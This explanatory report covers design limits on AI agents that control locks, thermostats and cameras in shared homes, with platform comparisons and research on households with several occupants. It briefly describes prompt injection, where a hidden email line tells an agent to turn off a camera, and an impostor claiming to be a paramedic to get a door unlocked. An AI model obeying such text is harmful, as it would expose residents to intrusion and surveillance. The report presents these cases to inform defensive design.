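# Limits on AI agents that control locks, thermostats and cameras in shared homes

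## How AI agents control devices in a home that several people share

An AI agent for the home is a program that checks and operates the home's connected devices. It usually runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It can turn a lock, raise the heating, dim a lamp or search a camera's recordings. Until recently, somebody had to press a button or write a rule for each thing a "smart home" did, but an agent can take a request in ordinary language and work out the steps. Usually one person sets up the system, but it affects everyone who lives there. Engineers, researchers on domestic abuse and legislators have each addressed what the agent may do, who can authorize it, and what the other residents can do about it. Their limits range from code that keeps a door locked to criminal law.

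### One command from start to finish

A platform is the service that connects a home's devices and passes commands to them. Google Home, Amazon Alexa and Apple Home are commercial platforms. Home Assistant is an open-source one whose makers publish how it works, so what happens after somebody at home says "I'm cold" is easiest to follow there.

Before an AI app such as Claude can control a home's devices, someone in the household gives it the address of the home's server and logs in to Home Assistant. The app then works through that person's account. The app and Home Assistant communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic, which makes Claude, introduced MCP in 2024, according to Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard*. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*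 explains that the platform gives the model tools, which are functions it can call to read information or control a device, along with written instructions for using them.

When a person says "I'm cold", they haven't specified a device, room or temperature, so the model first calls a tool that returns a plain-text snapshot of the home. The snapshot might show that the living-room thermostat is set to 18 degrees and the room is at 17.5. The model then picks an action and writes a second tool call, a short structured message with a function's name and the values to fill in (set temperature, living room, 20). Before the call runs, Claude asks the person for permission, unless they have chosen to always allow the tool.

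The platform then checks the request without using a language model. It checks whether the call comes from a signed-in account, whether the household has opened this thermostat to agents, and whether anyone has made the connection read-only. Rules like these are called permissions. They determine which devices an agent or a person may use and when, and software enforces them outside the model. If the call passes, the platform sends the command to the thermostat, which turns on the boiler. Changing something physical through a device is called actuating. The platform then sends the new state back to the model, which reports that the living room is heating to 20 degrees.

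The model chose the number 20, which nobody in the room had said. The platform checked only the account and the device, so it would have accepted 26 too. Companies now invite vague requests of this kind. Google (2026), for example, suggests that customers try "Make the living room a little warmer". Google's assistant also used to guess when several devices matched a request. GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026) reports that since November 2026 it has asked a short question instead, such as "Which bedroom?"

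*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that separates the steps further by passing every request through four stages. First, the agents load the current state of the devices and the written policy. They then propose actions, which they have no power to carry out. A root agent checks each proposal and issues a short-lived permit that names the device, the operation, the range of allowed values and an expiry time. The command goes out only after the permit is issued, and a separate agent records the outcome. The lights and speakers contain no AI, and simple software in front of them rejects any command that lacks a current permit or falls outside the allowed range. A thermostat setting of 20, for example, would have to fall within limits that somebody had written down. A remaining weakness is that the root agent issuing the permits is itself a language model.

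Checking permits added almost no delay in the prototype. Validating a permit took less than a hundredth of a millisecond in nearly every case, while each agent's model needed one to five seconds to respond, and a request that touched several devices took a median of 8 seconds. The testbed had only four agents and about ten devices, so the totals may not carry over to a larger house, but permit checks seem unlikely to become slower than the models. Home Assistant's developers had already complained in June 2024, in *AI agents for the smart home*, that nobody could expect a user to wait 8 seconds for a light. Much of Google's work on its assistant in 2026 went into reducing such delays, by up to a second and a half in one April update.

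### Fixed routines and agents that act unasked

A scheduled rule such as "At 10 pm, lock the door" works differently from an AI agent. A person sets the trigger and the action, no model is involved, and anyone who can open the app can read what the rule will do. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* contrasts a bedtime routine of this type, which locks up and turns everything off in a set order, with an agent that first checks whether the outside lights are still on or the thermostat is at an unusual setting. These checks make the agent more useful but less predictable.

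A user's request can conflict with a scheduled routine. In one scene of the HearthNet demonstration, a user had asked for light to work by, and minutes later a scheduled "evening wind-down" routine proposed dimming the lamps to 20%. The root agent checked the history, found that a person had requested the current setting and a schedule had triggered the new one, and left the lights alone. An ordinary routine cannot take this difference into account and would have dimmed them.

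An agent that acts unasked responds to an event in the house rather than a request. How much the model decides varies. In a 2024 example from the Home Assistant developers, a model checks whether each new song is country music, and if so the player skips it. The person sets in advance when the model runs and the one thing its answer can cause. Google went further in May 2026, when it let customers start automations by describing a scene for a camera to look out for, such as "Kids walk up to door" or "Luke gets out of car". The action is still fixed, but a model now judges whether the trigger has happened. This may take a minute or so, and Google tells customers not to rely on it for safety or security. Hermes, an agent from the AI group Nous Research, goes further still. Nous Research's *Home Assistant Integration* describes a plugin that receives every state change in the home as it happens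 and responds to events, with four tools for querying and controlling devices. Google's *Empowering service providers and hardware partners with Gemini for Home* describes the company's direction as a home that "acts proactively on your behalf".

The distinction between routines and agents has since become less clear because agents can now create routines. TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* (2026) describes an update, dated 11 November 2026, that lets outside agents connected to Google Home view, create and change automations. A single chat request can therefore create a rule that runs every night without the agent. The agent can turn the rule off but cannot yet delete it. Other people in the house, who never saw the chat, notice only the rule's effects.

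### Devices that sense and devices that actuate

Cameras collect information, lamps mostly carry out commands, and locks and thermostats do both, since a lock that responds to commands also reports when it turned. Limiting what agents can control does little to limit what they can see, and vice versa. Google blocks outside agents from unlocking doors, but the same connection gives them access to what Google calls "all of the devices and event history" in the home, including camera footage. Home Assistant's read-only option removes the tools that change anything but keeps the tools that read, so it protects against an overheated house but does nothing for someone who minds being watched.

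The uses that companies advertise show how much sensing reveals. Google's sample questions include "When did the nanny come home?" and "Where is my wife's car?" Its early testers asked an agent what the children did after school and got a summary, with clips, from all the cameras. Others used the devices' history to count a week's loads of laundry. Droid Life's *Google Home and Gemini for Home Just Got Massive Updates* (2026) reports that, for subscribers to Google's more expensive plan, face recognition now also uses clothing when a face is out of view. Business Today's *Amazon launches 5 new Alexa devices with AI upgrades* reports that the devices Amazon announced in October 2026 include a bedside clock that detects light sleep and a speaker with a camera that lets the owner check a room remotely.

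Sensing also feeds actuation. If the camera takes a visitor for Luke, the automation that waits for Luke goes off.

### What is on sale in late 2026

Google's assistant, Gemini for Home, first appeared in October 2025 and has replaced Google Assistant. By May 2026 it had reached 19 countries, and in June Google launched it in Germany and opened it to children. It was still in "early access" after an update on 25 November (Infobae, *Google mejora la velocidad y fluidez de Gemini para el Hogar*, 2026). Amazon's Alexa+ dates from 2025 and runs on models from Anthropic and Amazon. The models use what Amazon calls "experts", which are sets of software interfaces and instructions for one kind of task each. Alexa+ is free to Prime subscribers, and many early users found it inconsistent (Engadget, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). It reached Spain in spring 2026 and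 India on 16 September, and on 28 October Amazon (2026) announced five new devices for it.

*How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world*, by the journalist Shivam, describes how Samsung spreads its AI across appliances that connect through its SmartThings platform. It also describes how Apple's Home app is gaining features that describe and search camera recordings, while Apple's assistant Siri takes actions across a phone's apps. Shivam distinguishes between two standards: Matter, which lets devices of different brands work together, and MCP, which lets an AI application reach the system those devices belong to. Home Assistant has let language models control devices since June 2024.

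The newest agents to control home devices are ones that the platform's owner did not make. In September 2026 Google announced Home MCP, which opens Google Home to Claude, Hermes, OpenClaw and any other agent that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It launched only in the United States, for subscribers paying 20 dollars a month, and it runs alongside Gemini for Home without replacing it, as Infobae's *Dispositivos de Google Home podrán ser controlados por cualquier agente IA* (2026) reports. Home Assistant had already offered a similar connection.

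Good figures on use are scarce. Google counted more than 750 million devices accessible through its developer tools in 2025, up from 600 million a year earlier, but that total includes devices such as bulbs and plugs. Amazon's figure of nine billion interactions in India over twelve months covers every version of Alexa. In Spain, hundreds of thousands of customers had joined the Alexa+ early-access programme by December 2026 and used it 70% more than owners of the original Alexa, according to laSexta's *Alexa celebra en 2026 su mayor transformación* (2026), though early adopters were presumably keener on assistants to begin with. None of these figures measures how many homes have an agent running the heating or the locks.

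### An example household

Ana owns the device accounts. Ben is her partner, Chloe rents a room from them, and Dev comes once a week to clean. The house has a smart lock on the front door, a thermostat, a camera in the hallway, lights and a speaker that takes voice commands.

Ana is the administrator, which means her account can add devices, grant access and change settings. She, Ben and Chloe are occupants because they live there, whether or not they have accounts. Dev is a bystander. The devices sense and affect him, but he didn't choose them and can't configure them. Chloe is in effect a bystander too, since she has to cross the hallway to reach her room. The agent's principals are the people whose instructions it is meant to follow. Ana is certainly one, and Ben becomes one if Ana adds him as a member. CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update*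 reports that Google now allows even children under 13 to be members, who can then switch lights or unlock the front door. It is unclear whether Chloe is a principal, although the speaker picks up her voice too.

If Chloe says "I'm cold," the same loop runs on Ana's account and warms the house to 20 for everybody, including Ben, who was comfortable, and Ana, who pays the bill. Alexa+ can recognise household members by voice and by sight and adapts its answers to them, according to Business Today's *Amazon Alexa+ launches in India with AI powered features*. But knowing that Chloe spoke does not settle how much her wish should count. The question "Which bedroom?" only identifies a device, and the system never consults the other people in the house. If the thermostat has a dial, Ben still has a manual override, a control that works whatever the agent or the platform does, but he may not have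 one for the camera.

### Four sources of harm

Some harm will come from the agent's own errors, such as setting a thermostat to 26 degrees when 20 would do, or choosing Chloe's bedroom instead of Ana's. Home Assistant's developers warned in 2024 that a model presents its mistakes as truth and leaves the user to notice them, which is why they limited their example to skipping a song. Google warns that Home MCP can lead to "unexpected or even undesired behavior", depending on the agent.

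A stranger can also control the home's devices remotely through the agent. If Ana's agent reads her email as well as running her home, a message can carry a hidden line telling the agent to turn off the hallway camera, and the agent may treat that line as coming from Ana. This attack is called prompt injection. The account check doesn't stop it, because the request comes from Ana's own agent, which is properly signed in.

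That check also doesn't help when the person doing harm is Ana. She can ask every day when Ben came home, or turn down the heating while she is away and he is at home. Any one of these requests looks like ordinary housekeeping, and "Where is my wife's car?" is a suggested phrase. When they are part of a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rules by which one person restricts another's freedom, the law and the literature on domestic abuse call the pattern coercive control. Ben could do the same to Ana if he held the accounts, and either of them could do it to Chloe.

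The company behind the agent has interests too. Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told investors in October 2026 that customers who use its shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, spend 50% more than those who don't. Heavy shoppers may be more likely to use a shopping assistant, and Alexa for Shopping does not control heating. But Alexa+ controls home devices and also suggests brands, recommends gifts and places orders. A suggestion that gives Chloe honest reasons is advertising at worst. It becomes manipulation if it works by deceiving her or exploiting a weakness, and a system that has learned her routines is well placed to find one.

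## Which device actions an agent may take

If an agent switches off the wrong lamp, someone notices and switches it back on, but if it unlocks the front door at the wrong moment, a thief may enter and leave before anyone notices. Developers therefore set different limits for different actions, and they can place a limit at any of five points between the request and the device.

### Five places to stop an action

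Suppose somebody asks Ana's agent to unlock her front door. The model may decline, either because its developer trained it to be careful with locks or because Ana wrote "never unlock the door" in its instructions. If the agent's tool list contains no function that works a lock, the model can't unlock the door. If it does have such a function, the platform can still reject the call. The standard through which the platform reaches the device may also impose limits. Matter, the standard that the large platforms share, has its own list of who may do what. Finally, the hardware itself can prevent an action. Google's *Smart Home Garage Guide*, written for manufacturers, describes garage doors that can report an obstruction, or report that they are locked and won't respond to commands.

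Of the five, only the model's refusal depends on how it interprets a sentence. The model weighs an instruction in its prompt together with the user's request, the names of the devices and anything else it has read. It will usually obey the instruction, but a household makes thousands of requests a year, and a good enough reason (a parcel getting wet, a child locked out) may lead it to make an exception. A platform that rejects every unlock command ignores reasons, so it gives the same result even when the request began as a hidden line in an email.

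Home Assistant keeps the two kinds of limit in separate settings. Its guide to running a model on a computer in the house, *Ollama*, describes one field for instructions and another for tools. If Ana writes her rule about the door in the instructions field but leaves the lock available in the tools field, the model still has a working unlock function. Removing the lock from the tools field takes that function away, whatever the model concludes.

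Google has another reason to put its limits outside the model, since it doesn't choose the third-party agents that connect to its platform and can't know how well each one follows instructions.

As the thermostat example showed, code cannot distinguish a sensible request from a foolish one if both have the same form.

### Matter's access-control list

The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group that includes Apple, Google and Amazon, released the first version of the Matter smart-home standard in 2022. The *Matter Core Specification* requires every device to store an access-control list, and a controller without an entry has no rights over the device. Each entry lists the controllers it covers and how they prove their identity, and grants them a privilege level over all or part of the device.

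The lowest level, View, lets a controller read the device's state. Operate adds ordinary use, such as switching a light or choosing a temperature. Manage adds changes to the device's configuration, and Administer adds changes to the access-control list itself. (There is also a narrow level called Proxy View, for equipment that relays other devices' readings.)

When Ana pairs a new lock with Google Home, the lock creates the first entry in its access list, which gives Google's controller Administer rights. After that, only a controller with those rights can change the list. If she also wants the lock in Apple Home, she opens a pairing window from Google Home, and Apple's controller gets its own Administer entry. Each platform can edit only its own entries.

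These levels suit a thermostat well. A controller needs Operate to set the temperature and Manage to change the lowest and highest temperatures the thermostat will accept, so a controller with only Operate can adjust the heating only within those limits. The levels are a poor fit for a lock, because locking and unlocking are both Operate commands in the same part of the device, so no entry can allow one without the other. A lock can require a PIN for remote commands, but that setting also applies to both.

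A larger gap is that neither Ana nor her agent appears on Matter's list. The agent sends its request to Google, Google's controller passes it to the lock, and the lock checks the controller's credentials, which carry full rights. The lock therefore cannot distinguish a command Ana gave by tapping her phone from one a model produced. The list does keep out unpaired controllers, but Matter leaves it to the platform to distinguish the agent from its owner.

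### Household roles and spoken PINs

Platforms sort people into roles. Google Home has admins and members. Members can use the devices, and an admin decides whether each member may also see the home's activity or change its settings. Apple Home has an owner and residents, and the owner decides whether each resident may add accessories or control the home remotely. Since 2024 it has also had guests, who can use the locks, garage doors and alarms the owner picks. The owner can limit their access to set hours.

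Google lets a member under 13 unlock the front door after school, as CE Pro reported, but it doesn't let an outside agent unlock it, even for the administrator. The difference makes some sense, because the family knows the child and nobody can manipulate the child by hiding a line in an email. The agent has no role of its own. It works through the account of whoever connected it, so an agent that Ana connects starts with an administrator's permissions, and Google then removes particular actions.

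Voice control raises another difficulty, because a microphone picks up anyone within earshot. In 2016 Aaron Tilley reported in *Forbes* that a neighbour had unlocked a man's front door by shouting through it to Siri, Apple's assistant, on an iPad inside. To address this, Google's assistant issues a challenge before carrying out a sensitive command. By 2021 Google required what it called "secondary user verification" for devices that unlock doors, according to Chrome Unboxed.

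Google's documentation for manufacturers describes two kinds of challenge. In an acknowledgement, the assistant asks the person to confirm the command and goes ahead if they say yes. In the other kind, the assistant sends the command to the lock maker's server, which replies that it needs a PIN. The assistant asks the person for the PIN and resends the command with it, and the server checks the PIN before the bolt moves.

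Requiring an acknowledgement catches misheard commands but doesn't stop the neighbour, who can also say yes. A PIN stops him until he overhears it. It gives little protection against an agent that already has the number, perhaps from a chat where Ana once typed it, because the agent can fill it in itself.

### What Google bars outside agents from doing

When Google opened early access to Home MCP on 16 September 2026, it enforced the limits on its own servers. All the main reports agree that outside agents cannot unlock doors, including Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*, and Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude*. Tom's Guide adds that agents cannot open garage doors or disarm security alarms, and describes all three limits as hardcoded. The evidence for the garage and alarm limits is weaker because it comes from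 one outlet, but they fit Google's earlier practice. In March 2026 Google told users that its own Gemini phone app couldn't perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. According to *Agents At The Door*, from the newsletter AI Central, the ban on unlocking holds whatever other permissions the household has granted, so residents can't lift it.

AI Central lists four things an agent can do: find every room and device, read their current state, control them, and analyse the log of past events. Face-recognition data needs separate approval from a household manager. Constantin adds that an agent can speak through the home's speakers and access devices ranging from doorbells and thermostats to light bulbs. Infobae reports that Google also limits how often an agent can send requests. That may stop a faulty agent from flooding the system, but it would not stop one from turning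 off the heating, which takes only one request.

The blocked actions all let somebody in or lower the home's defences. None of the reported limits covers locking a door, closing a garage or arming an alarm. These actions help protect against burglars, but locking a door could leave a resident outside in December without a key, and closing a garage could hit a car that is halfway in. The reported limits don't cover temperature either.

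Setting up Home MCP currently takes some technical skill, which probably keeps out most households. The user has to create a project in Google Cloud, Google's service for developers, and configure the sign-in. As a shortcut, Google suggests asking the agent to do the configuration, so the agent may help set up its own access. The account holder still has to approve the connection.

Automations make the ban on unlocking harder to enforce. According to AI Central, agents could not create automations when Home MCP opened, but TecnoAndroid reported that Google's 11 November update lets them. The ban therefore has to cover the rules an agent writes as well as the commands it sends, or an agent could write a rule that unlocks the door at four every afternoon.

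### Home Assistant's exposure list

In Home Assistant, the household chooses which entities the voice assistant, Assist, can use. An entity is a single sensor or function of a device. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that this choice is meant to prevent voice commands from operating locks and garage doors by accident. Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 8* (2024) suggests exposing a door's sensor but hiding its lock, so that Assist can report whether the door is closed but cannot lock or unlock it.

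This is finer than a rule for the whole door, but the lock is still one entity, so exposing it lets an agent both lock and unlock the door. A household that wants the agent only to lock the door can write a short script that does so and expose the script instead of the lock.

The developers also advise exposing as little as possible, partly for accuracy. They recommend exposing fewer than 25 entities to small models running at home, because such models are more likely to make mistakes.

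Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* says that nothing is exposed to the assistant until the owner chooses it, but some users have reported otherwise. In *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, a discussion on the project's forum, Linwood reported that the defaults had exposed one door lock and left out another, and had expected neither. In another thread, *WTH Are all new entities exposed to Assist by default?*, a user with more than 6,000 entities complained that every new device arrived already exposed. These individual complaints may describe an older version or a forgotten setting, but they are a good reason to check the list of exposed entities before relying on it.

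Hiding a lock from Assist may not hide it from Claude. Home Assistant groups the tools it offers to AI apps into sets. The Device control set reaches only exposed entities, but the Home Assistant set can read everything and "perform any action", including unlocking a door that the owner has hidden. Since version 2026.10, released on 7 October, new installations offer every set by default, including any that add-ons bring later. Clubic's *Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison* states that devices remain subject to the permissions in Home Assistant, but according to the project's documentation, that is true of the Device control set and not of the Home Assistant set. The main safeguard on the Home Assistant set is that it requires an administrator's account, which Ana has.

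The read-only switch also has a gap. It applies to the main address that an AI app connects to, but each set of tools has its own address, where the switch has no effect. Ana can close most of these gaps at once by connecting the agent through an account without administrator rights. The agent then can't reach the wide set through any address, and the exposure list limits what it can do.

A short tool list can also allow more than it appears to. The documentation for Nous Research's Hermes lists eight categories of Home Assistant devices and services that the agent can act on, including lights, heating, "covers", scenes and scripts. The list omits locks, but in Home Assistant a cover can be a garage door as well as a blind, and a script can contain any action, including unlocking a door.

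### Rules for each function and each relationship

Designers of all these systems have to decide how finely to divide control. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things* (He, Golla and colleagues, USENIX Security 2018) is the best-known study of what people want. Its online survey of 425 people covered 22 functions of home devices, treating different functions of the same device separately, such as playing music and placing an order through a voice assistant. Participants said whether a spouse, a teenager, a child in elementary school, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should each be able to use a function always, never, or sometimes, depending on circumstances.

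Participants' answers varied sharply between functions of the same device and with who wanted access. They trusted spouses with nearly everything and neighbours with very little. For the people in between, many answered "sometimes", with conditions that included the time of day and the person's location. He and colleagues concluded that permissions should attach to functions, which they call capabilities, and that a system needs ways to express such conditions.

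By that standard, Matter's list is too coarse for locks. Google's two roles are also too coarse, since a babysitter and a visiting grandmother would both be members. Apple's scheduled guests come closer to meeting it. The study did not cover AI agents, and an agent doesn't fit any of the six relationships, because it acts for a person the household knows but may also act on text from a stranger.

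The survey's participants answered as owners of the devices, so the study records what owners would allow the babysitter, not what the babysitter would accept. People who say they want detailed rules also may not maintain them. Zeng and Roesner (2019) built an app with controls based on role and location and had seven households use it for a month. People who already trusted each other had little use for the restrictions. The sample was small, and the researchers chose homes without serious conflict. Still, the study suggests that most households will keep the default settings, so the defaults matter more than the options.

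### Sorting the actions in Ana's house

A workable default can start from how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and who would bear the consequences. The table applies those tests to Ana's house. The last column is a proposal, and no platform offers it as a package.

| Action | Who it affects | Harm if wrong | Can someone reverse it? | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
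| Switch the hallway light | Whoever is in the hallway | Low; higher on stairs at night | Yes, in seconds | Allow |
| Set the heating between 18 and 23 degrees | Ana, Ben and Chloe; Dev on cleaning days | Discomfort, cost | Yes, within an hour or two | Allow, with a limit on the number of changes per hour |
| Set the heating below 18 or above 23 | The same people, worst for anyone old, ill or very young | Serious if it lasts | The temperature, yes; illness, perhaps not | Block |
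| Lock the front door | Anyone outside without a key | Moderate, worse in cold weather | Yes, from inside or with a key | Allow if everyone has a key or code |
| Unlock the front door | Everyone, and their belongings | High | The door, yes; a theft, no | Block, except under a narrow grant |
| Create a new door code | Everyone | High, and easy to miss | Yes, once someone notices | Administrator only, without the agent |
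| Turn off the hallway camera | Everyone, in different ways | Depends on who wanted it off | The camera, yes; missing footage, no | Ask a person first |
| Search the camera's recordings | Ben, Chloe and Dev | Loss of privacy | No | Off unless the household has agreed to it |
| Create an automation | Whoever its actions affect | That of the worst action in it | Yes, once someone traces the cause | Only from actions the agent may already take |

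Some rows would change for a different household. If Chloe had a baby in her room, the minimum temperature should be higher. If Ana lived alone, locking the door would endanger nobody else, but it could leave her outside with no one to let her in.

The 18-degree minimum follows the World Health Organization's *Housing and Health Guidelines* (2018), which proposed 18 as a safe indoor temperature for the general population in cold seasons and advised that vulnerable people may need a higher one. The 23-degree maximum is based on comfort and cost, and another household might reasonably choose 25.

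A household can set these limits in the thermostat, on the platform or in the agent's prompt. Limits stored in the thermostat normally bind everyone, so Ben couldn't turn the dial to 24 when he had a fever. Limits on the platform can apply only to the agent, leaving people free to use the dial. HearthNet's permits fit this approach. Limits in the prompt are the easiest to write, but they depend on the model obeying them. Combining a wide range in the thermostat (say 12 to 28 degrees) with a narrower one for the agent on the platform would work better than either alone. The wide range would keep pipes from freezing, and the narrow one would catch most of the model's mistakes.

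An agent can misuse a thermostat while staying within its permitted temperature range. It could heat an empty house to 22 degrees for a fortnight, or change the setting every five minutes. Preventing this takes a rule about duration or frequency, which few people would think to write in advance.

### The case against hard blocks

Google's ban on unlocking protects most households with little inconvenience, since most people can turn a key. It is a much greater burden on someone who can't. For a resident who uses a wheelchair or has little movement in their hands, opening the door without help may be the most valuable thing a connected home can do. *"Accessibility Came by Accident"* (Pradhan, Mehta and Findlater, 2018) draws on 346 reviews of Amazon's Echo speaker that mentioned users with disabilities, and on interviews with 16 blind or visually impaired people who used voice assistants.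 It describes people relying on the devices for purposes their makers had not planned, such as speech therapy. A language model could make these assistants useful in more ways, because it can handle requests that don't follow a set phrase.

Households can meet much of this need without giving the model control of the lock. GoogleWatchBlog reported that in November 2026 Google began a public preview of digital house keys, which are stored in a phone and open compatible locks with a tap or without any contact. A wheelchair user carrying the phone can unlock the door by approaching it. Home Assistant's sentence triggers are another option. When somebody speaks to Assist, the software first checks the words against phrases the household has set. If one matches, the sentence never reaches the language model, so "Open the front door" can run the same fixed action every time. The household could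 restrict the command to a microphone inside the house, but a voice can carry through a door, as the neighbour showed in 2016.

Neither route helps someone who can't carry a phone and whose speech is too variable for a fixed phrase. That person benefits only if a model can work out what they mean, and a ban that nobody can lift would prevent this. It is better to let the household deliberately grant a permission that covers as little as possible. It might allow the agent to unlock the front door for this person between 8 am and 10 pm, while their phone or wheelchair is within a few metres of the door. Software outside the model would check the time and distance. An instruction hidden in an email could still make the agent unlock the door while the resident was beside it during those hours, but not at 3 am or while they were away.

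Emergencies are harder because they are rare and unpredictable. If Chloe collapses and the ambulance crew finds the door locked, an agent that can't open it has failed her. But if the agent may unlock the door in emergencies, an intruder could claim to be a paramedic, and the model may believe them. A fixed automation that unlocks the door when a smoke detector sounds doesn't depend on a model's judgment, and the household can decide beforehand whether to accept the risk of a false alarm. For medical emergencies, the agent could call a named neighbour or relative who has a key, or ask them to approve unlocking the door from their phone. This is slower than letting the agent unlock the door, and the delay will occasionally matter.

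The third objection is that owners should be free to control their own equipment. Ana may leave her front door open all day or give a key to the whole street, and many owners resent a company deciding what their devices will do. Home Assistant appeals to these owners, and its developers say that choosing what to expose puts the owner "in the driver's seat". Google's block also applies only to commands sent through Google, so if Ana adds the same Matter lock to Home Assistant, an agent there can unlock it.

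The block keeps an owner from giving an agent control of the lock without noticing, which is a fair reason to make it the default, though a determined owner can still get around it. The argument for making it permanent is stronger in Ana's house than it would be if she lived alone, because Chloe's room is behind the same front door and Chloe had no part in choosing the settings.

Parts of a narrower system already exist. For Matter locks in Google Home, 9to5Google reports that an owner can create guest profiles with specific lock access, and Apple lets owners limit guests' access to set hours. Dev could have a code that works on Tuesdays from ten to one, so Ana wouldn't need to let the agent open the door for him. The platforms don't offer a similar grant for an agent, which would let it use one function of one device, for a named person, until a stated time. HearthNet's permits come close,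 but they exist only in a prototype.

Even a well-designed grant needs a rule about who may issue it. On every platform described here, only the administrator may issue one, so Chloe would have to ask Ana before the agent could let her in.

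## Whose instructions the agent follows when occupants disagree

Ana, Ben and Chloe share a house with one thermostat. Ana likes the living room at 22 °C, Ben at 19 °C and Chloe at 20 °C, and over one evening each asks the agent for their preferred temperature. If the agent always obeys the latest request, whoever asks last gets their way. To do better, it has to recognize that the requests came from three people, decide how much weight to give each one, and keep to that decision when one of them presses for a change.

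### How the system tells occupants apart

A typed request arrives with an account, so whatever Ben types on the tablet Ana left on the sofa counts as hers.

Phones can help a system tell residents apart. In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) built an app that recognised each resident's phone, so newcomers needed no password. Bluetooth transmitters in the rooms let the app work out which devices each phone was near. The method gets a resident's location wrong when they leave their phone in another room, and it cannot recognise young children without phones.

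A smart speaker can identify who gave a command only by voice. Recognition software takes a few recordings of each resident, reduces them to numbers that describe the sound of the voice, and compares each new command with those numbers. Chandra and Navneet (2025), in *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, describe a household app that collects five clips of five to ten seconds, keeps the numbers on the device and deletes the clips. They report that the app identified the right person while several people were talking, but they give no error rate.

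Companies that sell home assistants generally don't publish error rates for recognizing occupants, so the usable figures come from laboratory tests that are several years old. In 2020 Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck reported an equal error rate of 0.87% for their speaker-recognition model, ECAPA-TDNN, on a standard set of celebrity interviews. At the equal error rate, a system accepts the wrong speaker as often as it rejects the right one. A household that gave 30 spoken commands a day would see an error about every four days at that rate, and probably more often because relatives sound alike, commands are short and the television may be on. For faces, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2018 that the best algorithms failed in about 0.2% of searches through photographs of 12 million people. Those were mostly posed portraits, whereas a hallway camera often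 catches someone side-on in poor light. Google's use of clothing to identify people whose faces are out of view may help, but it could fail when occupants borrow each other's clothes.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language-model assistants whose use involves more than one person. In some studies, the assistant mistook a nearby or similar-sounding speaker for its main user, so one person's remark changed another's request or gave access to another's information. Assistants in shared homes and cars also attributed one person's history to someone else.

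The system also needs a rule for voices it doesn't recognise. Google's speakers have generally withheld personal results, such as the calendar, from these voices while carrying out ordinary device commands for anyone in the room. This is convenient for visitors, but it bypasses any limits the household has set elsewhere. One mother in Zeng and Roesner's study found that her Amazon Echo ignored the limits set in the researchers' app. She took advantage of this to let her mother-in-law control the house without installing anything. But she also wanted the Echo to recognise voices, because her youngest son, who had no phone, could control the house through it too.

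A reasonable rule would let a speaker the agent doesn't recognize do what a guest could do by hand, such as switching on a light or turning the thermostat a little, but not access recordings or history. The worst choice is to run the command with the account holder's permissions, because anyone the agent failed to recognize would then have administrator access.

### Why models trained on one user struggle with several

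Even when an agent can tell that Ana, Ben and Chloe have each spoken, its chat model reads its input as a transcript with fixed roles, usually one for the developer's instructions, one for the user and one for the assistant. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that this format has no place for a second user. Software works around this by putting everyone's messages in the single user role, with names attached as ordinary text ("Ben: make it 19"). The model reads the name like any other word, and anyone who can add text to the conversation can add a name.

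Training reinforces the agent's habit of treating everyone in a home as one user. Developers first show the model requests, each paired with a good answer. They then collect people's judgments about which of two answers is better and train a reward model to turn those judgments into a single score. The score doesn't indicate for whom an answer is better, so if an answer pleases one occupant and annoys another, the score can only reflect a blend of their reactions.

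This process doesn't teach the model how to settle a conflict between people of different standing. Yang and colleagues expect it to rely instead on surface features, such as how assertively or how much each person speaks. In Ana's house, the model would then follow "It's boiling in here, turn it down" over "It could be a bit warmer, maybe", regardless of who had the stronger claim on the room.

### A formula for several principals

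Yang and colleagues write the task of serving several people as a choice among possible actions:

**choose the action *a* that maximises Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F(C, Π)**

For each person *i* the agent serves, Uᵢ is how well an action suits that person, given their private information Cᵢ and level of authority pᵢ. The weight wᵢ is how much Uᵢ counts. The agent picks from F, the set of actions that the policy Π permits given the shared information C, the action with the highest weighted sum of the Uᵢ.

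Two kinds of hard rule limit what the agent may do. A precedence rule forbids it from satisfying a lower-ranked request at the expense of a conflicting higher-ranked one. An access rule forbids it from revealing one person's private information to anyone the policy doesn't authorise. Benefit to other people, however large, doesn't justify an exception to either rule. If Chloe's sleep data is private to her, the agent may not tell Ana about it, even if that would help Ana plan the heating.

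The formula takes the weights as inputs, so someone has to choose them. In a home, that is usually whoever set up the account or a product designer who never met the household.

### What happened when 26 models faced conflicting users

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench to test how well models follow such rules, and ran 26 models on it, including 2026 releases such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. All the scenarios are set in workplaces. In one, a chief executive tells the agent to halt development of a new model while an engineer asks it to continue and post updates to a personal blog. In another, the agent guards a salary database that an HR director may consult but an engineer may not. In the last, it schedules a meeting for people with different calendars.

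The first scenario measures whether the model carries out the right instructions correctly. The second gives a privacy score for keeping restricted information from people without access and a usefulness score for answering people who have access. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Accuracy when requests agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
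| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2 | 86.8 | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4 | 82.0 | 97.0 | 72.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 62 | 88.8 | 85.1 |

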